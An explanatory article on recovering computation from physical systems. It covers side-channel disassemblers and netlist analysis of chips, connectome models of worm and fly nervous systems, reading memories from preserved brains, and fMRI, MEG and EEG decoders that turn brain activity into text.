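Transistors use power when they switch, and different instructions make different transistors switch. A chip's power consumption therefore varies slightly with the instructions it is carrying out, and so do the weak electromagnetic waves it gives off. Engineers call such signals side channels. Attackers use them to steal encryption keys, but the signals can also reveal the program. A disassembler normally translates a program's stored code into readable instructions. A side-channel disassembler tries to recover those instructions from the signals, without access to the code.

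Cristiani, Lecomte and Hiscock (2019), in *A Bit-Level Approach to Side Channel Based Disassembling*, described how this usually works. The engineer gets a second copy of the chip and runs known code on it, recording the signal during each instruction. The neighbouring instructions and the data vary at random, so that the only thing the recordings of an addition have in common is the addition. For each type of instruction c, the engineer calculates the average recording and how individual recordings vary around it. These statistics are the template for c. Given a new recording x from the target chip, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came from instruction c:

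P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x).

The template gives P(x | c), the probability of the recording x when the chip runs an instruction of type c, and P(c) is how common that type is. From these, the disassembler calculates how probable each type of instruction is given the recording, and picks the most probable.

Suppose at a certain moment the chip uses 10 units of power on average during an addition and 12 during a jump, which sends the processor to a different part of the program. In both cases, individual measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A measurement of 10.8 is about 1.5 times as likely during an addition as during a jump. Real templates combine many such measurements, so they can separate instructions much more reliably.

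It also helps to know which instructions tend to follow which. Programs often compare two numbers and then jump, depending on the result. Suppose the previous instruction was a comparison, after which jumps are ten times as common as additions. Then the measurement of 10.8 probably came from a jump after all, by odds of nearly seven to one. To apply this reasoning to a whole program, engineers use a hidden Markov model, which finds the sequence of instructions c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on that gives the largest product of the terms

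P(xᵢ | cᵢ) × P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁).

The first term measures how well each recording fits the instruction's template, and the second how often that instruction follows the one before it.

In 2010, Thomas Eisenbarth and colleagues built the first complete side-channel disassembler, for a small PIC microcontroller. It inferred instructions from the chip's power consumption, using a hidden Markov model of likely instruction sequences. According to Cristiani and colleagues, it recognised 70% of instructions in test code but only 40% in real programs, and the hidden Markov model accounted for a few percentage points. In 2015, Daehyun Strobel's team published SCANDALee, which measured electromagnetic emissions at 20 positions over a similar chip and did much better.

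Later teams reported even higher figures, though mostly for test code. In *Power-Based Side-Channel Instruction-Level Disassembler* (2018), Park and colleagues reported identifying instructions and the registers they used on an 8-bit chip, with a success rate of at least 99.03%. In *Multimodal Instruction Disassembly with Covariate Shift Adaptation and Real-time Implementation* (2024), Bai, Park and Forte combined power and electromagnetic measurements from an Arduino, a small hobbyist computer, and tested their system on six short programs.

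| Disassembler | Signal | Instructions recognised in test code | In real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2010 | power | 70% | 40% |
| Msgna and colleagues, 2014 | power | 100% | not reported |
| SCANDALee, 2015 | electromagnetic | 96% | 88% |
| Park and colleagues, 2018 | power | 99% | not reported |
| Cristiani and colleagues, 2019 | electromagnetic | 95% | not reported |
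| Bai and colleagues, 2024 | both | 99% | 90% |

The last column matters most. The perfect score in the table deserves some suspicion because the SCANDALee team could not reproduce it. Even a disassembler with 90% accuracy gets a sequence of twelve instructions entirely right only about 28% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

A chip's signals can also shift between training and use, for example after a restart. Bai and colleagues' system began at 78% on the real programs and reached 90% as it adjusted its templates to new recordings. A smaller version, which kept up with the running chip, reached 80%.

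Cristiani and colleagues tried to recover the individual bits that encode each instruction instead of recognising the instruction as a whole. As the processor fetches a new instruction, each bit changes from 0 to 1, changes from 1 to 0, or stays the same, and a probe in the right position can detect the difference. They recovered 99.41% of bits correctly. An instruction on their chip has 14 bits, so if errors were independent, about 92% of instructions would be recovered without error, close to the 95% that Bai and colleagues give for this system. The method also recovers numbers and register names inside the instruction, and needs less knowledge of how the chip works.

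Faster chips are harder to read. They often work on several instructions at once, so the signals overlap, and some change their voltage and speed as they run. Bai and colleagues found that they needed up to 40 measurements per clock cycle, which would mean 4 billion per second for a chip running at 100 megahertz. Even so, *A Deep-Learning Approach to Side-Channel Based CPU Disassembly at Design Time* reports success rates of 96.01% and 93.16% in tests on simulated and measured signals from two commercial processors running at 100 megahertz or more.

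A correct list of instructions comes close to algorithm recovery, since it gives the steps the processor took. But it covers only one run, so if the program never reached its error-handling code, that code will be missing. Someone also still has to read the instructions and work out that they sort data, say, or decrypt a message.

### Finding registers and adders in a netlist

Engineers can also work from the wiring, as Jonas and Kording tried to do. Engineers do this to check chips for hidden additions or copied designs, or to replace parts that are no longer made. A raw netlist lists only the connections between transistors and wires, which can number in the thousands or millions, without any names or purposes.

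Engineers first group transistors into logic gates, which is fairly easy because designers build gates in a few standard ways. They then look for circuits that can store a bit. These often contain a loop, such as two inverters that each feed the other, so that a value persists until something overwrites it. Eight storage circuits that share control wires, and so load new values at the same moment, probably form a one-byte register.

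To find an adder, engineers can look for its smallest part, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry from the previous column:

| A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program goes through the netlist, takes each small group of gates that has three inputs, and works out its output for all eight input combinations. This identifies the group's function among the 256 possible functions of three bits. If two groups have the same three inputs, and one matches the "sum" column of a full adder's truth table while the other matches the "carry out" column, the program has found a full adder. This works however the designer arranged the gates, because the program compares their outputs.

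The program next looks for full adders whose carry output feeds another's carry input. A chain of eight is a candidate for a one-byte adder, and the direction of the carries shows which bit is the least significant, which an observer with a single snapshot of the cash register's wires could not tell. Switching whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0 turned an AND gate into an OR gate, but a full adder remains a full adder, because swapping every 0 and 1 in its table gives the same eight rows in a different order.

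The engineer can then check the candidate by testing every input. Two bytes and a carry have 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations, which a computer can test in a moment. Adders for much larger numbers have too many combinations to test, so engineers use software that attempts to prove that the circuit always adds correctly. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for every circuit, but it usually works for adders because their structure is regular. Designers who want to protect a chip can make the job harder, for example by using gates that look identical under a microscope but compute different functions.

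All of this can be done without recording any activity, but it can't show which program the chip is running, because the program is in memory. The processor's wiring is the same for *Donkey Kong* as for *Pitfall*, which is another reason not to expect a transistor devoted to either game. To understand a console playing a game, someone would need both the processor's design and the game's instructions.

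### Why the engineers did better

The engineers started with more knowledge than Jonas and Kording did. Bai and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the chip's instruction set, can tell when the program starts, can train a classifier, and lacks only the sequence of instructions. Jonas and Kording had far better recordings, in which a handful of wires carried the current instruction, but their methods did not use the fact that processors have instructions.

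*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that Jonas and Kording's study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording made a similar point when they said they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. But the lack of a theory can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Kording trained a network without a theory of processors, and it still did much better than the standard methods because it had thousands of labelled examples. Engineers building a disassembler get their labels by choosing which instructions to run on a copy of the chip, so they know which instructions produced each recording they train on.

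This help also limits what the engineers can discover. A disassembler works from a fixed list of instructions, so a simple version would misidentify an undocumented instruction as the most similar one on the list. A search for full adders won't find a circuit that does arithmetic in a way nobody has thought of.

Researchers can control what a person sees or hears and label the brain recordings accordingly, but they have no instruction set or parts list for the brain. Jonas and Kording thought a correct guess about the brain's structure would be fairly easy to test. But the number of possible structures is enormous, and experiments have so far ruled out few of them.

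## The worm and the fly: nervous systems with a complete wiring diagram

For a few small animals, biologists have a connectome, a complete map of the connections in a nervous system. It is something like a chip's netlist, but brains don't come with an instruction set. Biologists in Cambridge published the first connectome in 1986, for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from picture to picture. Their map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed without justification that a few neurons were typical of the others.

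A connectome shows which neurons connect to each other and how many synapses each pair shares. At a synapse, one neuron releases chemicals that excite or inhibit another. The connectome doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how fast it acts. Jonas and Kording could simulate a chip from its wiring because they already knew how a transistor behaves. Neurons vary much more than transistors, so it is less clear how much of a nervous system's computation we can work out from its connections.

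### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel through its nervous system. They engineered worms whose neurons contained two sets of proteins. One set activated the neuron when a laser struck it, and the other glowed more brightly when the neuron was active. They held each worm still, activated a single neuron in its head for up to half a second, and watched the other neurons there. Thirty seconds later they activated another, and continued this way for up to 40 minutes. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

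In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. A second test identified pairs where one neuron reliably had no effect on the other, and many pairs passed neither test. The wiring partly predicted the results. A neuron was more likely to affect another if the two were directly connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between them grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs showed no effect.

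A neuron can also affect another through intermediaries, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to include the indirect routes. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then scored the simulation with a measure called R². If y is the measured response for a pair, ŷ the predicted response, and ȳ the average response over all pairs, then

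R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. The researchers then adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to match the measurements, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about strength and sign explained only part of the error.

Some of the signals did not travel through the wiring. Neurons also release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. In 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, a smaller share of pairs of neurons affected each other, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron for which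 the simulation had predicted none. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and some of the signals took less than a second.

Wrong assumptions in the simulation may also have contributed to the poor fit, as may variation between trials, since the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. The engineered worms also crawled at only about 0.02 millimetres per second off the microscope, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so signals may travel differently in a healthy animal.

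The measured effects were better than the wiring at predicting which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation. Modellers can now compare their simulations with the atlas, as *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does for the neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards. But like Wang and Kording's map of the chip, the atlas shows which parts influence which others and doesn't show what they compute.

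### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). They gave a computer the wiring and a task, and had it find the missing details.

Signals from the facets of a fly's eye pass through layers of neurons in repeating columns, one for each facet. The columns are so alike that Lappalainen and colleagues could piece together a typical pattern of wiring from partial maps and repeat it 721 times. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Apart from the light-sensing cells, which also respond to the image, the voltage Vᵢ of each neuron followed a rule of this form:

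τᵢ × (rate of change of Vᵢ) = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × max(0, Vⱼ).

Without any input, the neuron drifts towards its resting voltage rᵢ, and τᵢ sets how slowly. Each neuron j that connects to it pushes its voltage up or down, by an amount that depends on Vⱼ and on the weight wᵢⱼ, but has no effect while Vⱼ is below zero. Each weight is a product:

wᵢⱼ = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse.

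The connectome gives the number of synapses in each connection, and the signalling chemicals and receptors of each cell type indicate the connection's sign. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type have the same τ and r, and that connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

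To find these numbers, they trained the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. A small second network, the decoder, made the estimate from the activity of the model's neurons at a single instant. The decoder couldn't work out the motion by itself, as an overly flexible probe might, because detecting motion requires comparing earlier and later images.

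They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the predictions of the ten that did best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones, while the neurons that feed into them don't respond to direction.

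Lappalainen and colleagues could also examine how the model detects motion. One subtype, T4c, responds to bright edges moving upwards. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and delayed inhibition from a point higher up. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the excitation arrives well before the inhibition. An edge moving down reaches the upper point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Experimenters had already found fast excitation and delayed, offset inhibition in real T4 cells, so this analysis comes close to algorithm recovery.

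In one group of the 50 versions, T4c wrongly preferred downward motion, and in another it had no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the versions with the correct direction, 5.316 for those with the opposite direction, and 5.357 for those with none. The first two figures differ by less than half a percent, presumably because the decoder can learn to use either signal. A recording of T4c would rule out the wrong versions. That would also correct the predictions for two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, whose responses to light were reversed in the versions where T4c preferred downward motion. Even the versions with the correct direction wrongly predicted that a cell type called Tm4 responds positively to flashes of light.

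The models needed both the full wiring and training on the task. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, they predicted most preferences for brightening or dimming but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect to which also did poorly. Lappalainen and colleagues also had to choose the task, and they knew from earlier experiments that this circuit detects motion. In Marr's terms, they started at the top level, with what the circuit computes, and used the wiring to work out the algorithm.

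Seung (2024) tried to do without that knowledge in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He traced connections back towards the eye to predict which part of the visual field each neuron responds to and what shape of stimulus it responds to most strongly. He concluded that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and that they signal the orientation of lines and edges. Like an engineer's search for adders in a netlist, this method depends on recognising a familiar pattern, in this case one known from other visual systems. Seung offered the result as a prediction for others to test.

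### Predicting what makes a fly feed

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. They didn't train the model, and its only free parameter was the strength per synapse, which was the same throughout the brain.

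Shiu and colleagues concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

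They then tested 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding area. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make MN9 fire. In living flies, activating neurons with light lifted the proboscis for 10 of those 11 types, and for 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect. Shiu and colleagues describe this as more than 90% accuracy, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are better evidence, because 11 types chosen at random would have included only one or two that lift the proboscis.

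The model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which makes flies extend the proboscis when activated. Phantom inhibits a second neuron that inhibits a third, and the third helps to drive feeding, so activating Phantom may work by lifting that inhibition. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to lift. The model also missed Usnea. Flies in which Usnea couldn't process neuropeptides behaved like flies in which Usnea was silenced, which suggests that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, the kind of signal that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out.

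Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because both the taste neurons and the motor neurons are in the brain map. Walking also depends on neurons that run down to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and these were incomplete in that map.

### A fly brain in a virtual body

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed standards of success.

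Eon then published a blog post saying it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists asked how the brain model could control the legs when it seemed to have no nerve cord, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. The video showed a virtual body moving while connected to a brain model, but it didn't show that the brain's wiring caused the movements. Eon released no scientific paper or code that would let others check.

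Before making the claim, Eon had approached Brunton and Tuthill, two neuroscientists at the University of Washington, about a collaboration that never happened, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and their colleagues attached the worm's connectome to a virtual fly, a deliberately absurd model built to show how little such a video proves. The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's network, and an artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. They left the worm's network fixed and trained the artificial one by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, here the movements of a real fly. The virtual fly learned to walk, although worms have no legs. As with the rock that supposedly plays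 chess, the result may have come mostly from the translation.

Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment. The research team had suggested that a randomly connected network would work just as well as the worm's, but hadn't tested one. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained part might have used a rhythm from the worm's circuits. Walking is still poor evidence that a model works like a fly, but the experiment doesn't show that the worm's wiring contributed nothing.

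Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, with the fly's connectome as the controller, and reported stable performance on several kinds of movement. To credit the wiring for results like these, researchers need to compare it with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did. Future models can include the missing nerve cord, because *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the first adult fly connectome that joins the cord to the brain.

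### Why the same wiring can compute different things

Suppose neuron C receives one excitatory connection from A and an equally strong one from B. C computes OR if a single input is enough to make it fire, and AND if it needs both. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases because it doesn't record C's threshold. An observer can resolve this ambiguity by recording C while only A is active, since it doesn't depend on how we label the voltages.

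Knowing a circuit's behaviour isn't enough to work out its details either. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit for the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in their synapse strengths and their cells' electrical properties, yet widely different settings produced almost the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of model circuits that all have their cells start and stop firing in the same order. Seven of the circuits' 15 adjustable numbers varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

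The details missing from a wiring diagram can matter more than the ones it includes. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that a circuit's rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties, which a connectome doesn't show. But *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that injecting current into one cell can shift the timing of others, which reveals differences between circuits that otherwise look identical.

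Lappalainen and colleagues tested when wiring helps predict neurons' activity, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the true activity is known. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons in the two networks. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. Sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do the task, which is encouraging because real nervous systems are sparse. When the copies also started with rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density of connections.

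Recording some of the neurons can also narrow the possibilities. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how many are needed. They used a simulated network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, had the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

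The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance, including in networks based on the fly's sense of direction and on the circuits that move a fly larva. Without the connectome, the method failed. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent signals needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a mixture of three signals, its dimensionality is three, and a small sample of neurons may be enough.

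This helps explain why wiring can be very useful but not sufficient. If each of the worm's 302 neurons has two unknown properties, there are 604 numbers to find, compared with more than 90,000 if every possible connection is unknown too. But the teachers were simulations without the neuropeptide signals that Randi and colleagues found, so a real brain may need more recordings. Testing the theory on a real brain requires wiring and activity from the same animal. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish.

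### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

A preserved brain has wiring but no activity. Someone could read a memory from it only if the structure holds the memory and they know how to interpret that structure.

A simple model shows how information can be read from fixed connections. In the memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), and storing a pattern sets the connection between two units to the product of their values. If four units store the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1, the connections between the first and fourth units and between the second and third are positive, and the other four are negative. An observer can infer from the connections alone that the stored pattern was either +1, −1, −1, +1 or its reverse, −1, +1, +1, −1. To learn that the pattern stands for a face or a smell, the observer would also have to know what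 makes each unit switch on. Real brains store many memories in overlapping sets of neurons, and nobody knows their storage rule this precisely.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in the physical traces of memory. About 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. But the respondents had no clear consensus on which physical features are critical, or at what scale. To decode a memory from a scan, the scan has to capture the right features. If a memory depends on molecules that an electron microscope can't distinguish, a perfect wiring diagram could leave it out.

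Some evidence suggests that memories can survive while a brain is inactive. During certain operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* (2024) notes that long-term memory and personality survive without major damage. People whose hearts stopped from cold in avalanches have also recovered. Long-term memories must therefore last in some form that doesn't need continuous activity, though short-term memories probably do need it.

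The experiment that came closest to preserving a particular memory used worms. Experimenters trained them, cooled them to a glass-like state, and revived them, and the worms still showed the behaviour they had learned. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), one of whose authors ran the study, acknowledges that no independent team has replicated the result, and that a worm's roughly 300 neurons are far fewer than the 86 billion in a human brain. The experimenters already knew what the worms had learned, and they inferred that the memory had survived from the worms' behaviour, not by reading it from the preserved tissue.

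A direct test would use the same kind of ground truth without reviving the animals. One team could train some animals to avoid a particular smell and others to avoid a particular sound, then preserve their brains. A second team would have to tell from the structure alone which animals had learned which. Researchers decoding a living person's brain can show the person thousands of pictures and record the activity that accompanies each one. A preserved brain no longer responds to anything, so the second team would have to learn from other preserved brains whose training it knew. Success would still fall well short of reading an unknown memory, because the team would be choosing between two known possibilities.

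## Words and pictures decoded from human brain activity

Researchers can label recordings of a living person's brain with what the person was hearing, seeing or trying to say at the time. But these recordings are much cruder than Jonas and Kording's recordings of the chip. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. Blood flow responds to neural activity a few seconds late, and a scanner typically takes one image every two seconds, during which a storyteller may say about five words. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the skull, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Both are fast enough to follow speech but blur signals from different places. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons or small groups of them but require surgery.

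These signals rarely single out one word, so most decoders combine them with a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next. The language model makes the output readable but also makes it harder to tell how much of the text came from the brain.

### How a language decoder works

In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into continuous text. It predicts the brain activity that many candidate sentences would cause, and looks for the sentence whose predicted activity best matches the recording. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the decoder and tried to improve it in *The Capacity of Thought*.

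To make these predictions, researchers need a model of one person's brain. The person lies in the scanner and listens to stories for about 16 hours. An early language model, GPT-1, turns each word and the few words before it into a list of numbers, called features, which tend to be similar for passages with similar meanings. The researchers then pick the 10,000 or so most informative voxels. For each one, a method called ridge regression finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that make this total as small as possible:

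Σₜ (rₜ − Σₖ wₖxₜₖ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ².

Here rₜ is the voxel's activity in scan t, and xₜₖ is the value of feature k for the words the person heard shortly before. The first part measures how badly the weights predict the voxel's activity. The second part penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting the noise in the recording. The result is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from text.

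The decoder can't test every possible sentence, because its vocabulary of 4,668 words allows about 5 × 10³⁶ sequences of ten words. Instead, it builds its text one word at a time and keeps only a few of the best sequences so far. At each step, the language model supplies likely next words for each sequence, the encoding model predicts the brain activity for each extended sequence, and the decoder keeps the sequences whose predictions best fit the recorded activity. A similar search in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) keeps 12 sequences and tests the 96 most likely continuations of each, for 1,152 candidates per step. A word outside those 96 can't appear in the text, even if the person heard it clearly.

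Bayes' theorem describes this combination of evidence, as it did for the chip's instructions. If s is a candidate sequence of words and r is the recording, then

P(s | r) ∝ P(r | s) × P(s).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(s), the prior, comes from the language model and measures how likely the words are before anyone looks at the recording. P(r | s) comes from the encoding model. If the noise in every voxel follows the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, and r̂ᵥ(s) is the activity that the model predicts in voxel v, then

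P(r | s) ∝ exp(−Σᵥ (rᵥ − r̂ᵥ(s))² / 2σ²).

This gets larger as the predictions get closer to the recording. Real noise is more complicated, so the decoder uses a noise model estimated from data.

A strong prior can supply words that the recording doesn't. Suppose the decoded text so far is "she poured a cup of", and the language model gives "tea" a probability of 0.2 and "sand" a probability of 0.001. The table shows the combined odds for three recordings.

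| What the recording favours | Odds of "tea" to "sand" |
|---|---|
| "tea", by 3 to 1 | 600 to 1 |
| neither | 200 to 1 |
| "sand", by 3 to 1 | 67 to 1 |

The decoder writes "tea" every time. If the storyteller said "tea", the decoder is right, but it would have been right without the recording. It would write "sand" only if the recording favoured that word by more than 200 to 1. When the prior is weaker, the recording can determine the word. For example, after "in the field she saw a", the language model might give "dog" a probability of 0.03 and "horse" 0.02. A recording that favours "horse" by 3 to 1 then makes "horse" the better choice by 2 to 1.

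Some decoders let their designers adjust how much the language model counts relative to the brain recording. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) puts the two scores on a common scale and adds them with a chosen weight. It also points out that mistakes can build up, since one wrong word changes what the language model predicts next. Researchers who translate a neural network's activations into text also have to worry about priors.

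### What Tang's decoder recovered

According to the scores Suvakovic and colleagues quote, about a quarter of the words in Tang's decoded text also occurred in the passage the person had heard. Their rebuilt version of the decoder scored 18% on three other stories, and about 20% after they added voxels and used a newer language model to propose words. Some of these matches are words like "the", which would appear in any English text. But a decoder that works from meaning will often paraphrase, and counting matching words gives little credit for that.

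It is therefore more useful to compare the meaning of the two texts and measure how far the decoder beats chance. Tang's team estimated chance from text that the language model wrote without any brain data, which controls for the model's prior. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), a decoder trained on ten hours of recordings from the same person scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. This is strong evidence that the recordings contributed information, but the text could still be inaccurate.

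Tang and Huth tested whether a decoder trained on some people would work on someone else. They recorded three people and decoded each one's brain activity with decoders trained on the other two. Using recordings of all three listening to the same stories or watching the same silent films, they trained linear models to predict each voxel in one brain from the activity of another. When one person heard a new story, these models converted that person's activity into predictions of the other two people's activity, which the existing decoders turned into words.

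This method scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance with 70 minutes of shared stories and 8.3 with 70 minutes of silent film. The silent-film score was more than half the score from ten hours of the listener's own data, even though the listener had provided no language data. Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, hope this will help people whose brain injuries make it hard both to speak and to understand stories. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, reports that collecting more hours from each person helps a new decoder more than adding people does.

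### Decoders that work without the brain

Suvakovic and colleagues built a second decoder, which feeds fMRI recordings directly into Llama 3.2, a much newer language model. It picked the correct next word of a story from 100 options 43% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. When they replaced all the recordings with zeros, it was still right about 43% of the time, so its accuracy came from the language model rather than the recordings.

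Many attempts to decode text from EEG share a problem that comes partly from how researchers test them. In teacher forcing, the program receives the correct previous word before it predicts each new one, even if its own last guess was wrong. A language model corrected this way can produce much of a sentence without using the EEG. Jo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* by training and testing a decoder on every combination of real EEG and random noise, with and without teacher forcing. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), some systems do about as well on noise as on EEG with teacher forcing, and several prominent ones can't produce anything worth scoring without it.

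Other shortcuts are harder to notice. A test may include sentences that were also in the decoder's training data, recorded from a different person. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, recommends holding back an entire story from training so that the test sentences are new. Timing can also help a decoder guess words, because researchers often cut an MEG recording into windows that start when each word starts, and the spacing of the windows may reveal which words are long.

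*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) checked for this by replacing the brain signals with artificial ones that preserved only the arrangement of the windows. In Brain2Qwerty, a Meta decoder that works out what people are typing, this reduced accuracy on individual characters from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected from guessing. Brain2Qwerty therefore gets most of its accuracy from the brain signals, as its designers claimed.

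Meta released a second version in 2026. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in an MEG machine, hearing sentences and then typing them without seeing the screen. The scores in The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* show what the language model added:

| Version | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal decoder alone | 28% | 55% |
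| With statistics on common letter sequences | 26% | 43% |
| With a large language model | 31% | 39% |

The large language model got more words right but more characters wrong, because when the signal is weak it tends to write a fluent sentence unrelated to what the person typed. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". The signal decoder got 45% of words right without any language model. *Myovox* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers concluded that the decoder's quality matters most for the final result.

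Only 22% of the words decoded from the best volunteer were wrong, a low error rate for a method that needs no surgery. But most of the signal comes from the part of the brain that moves the fingers. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding speech from MEG, says it is unclear how people who can't move their fingers could use such a system.

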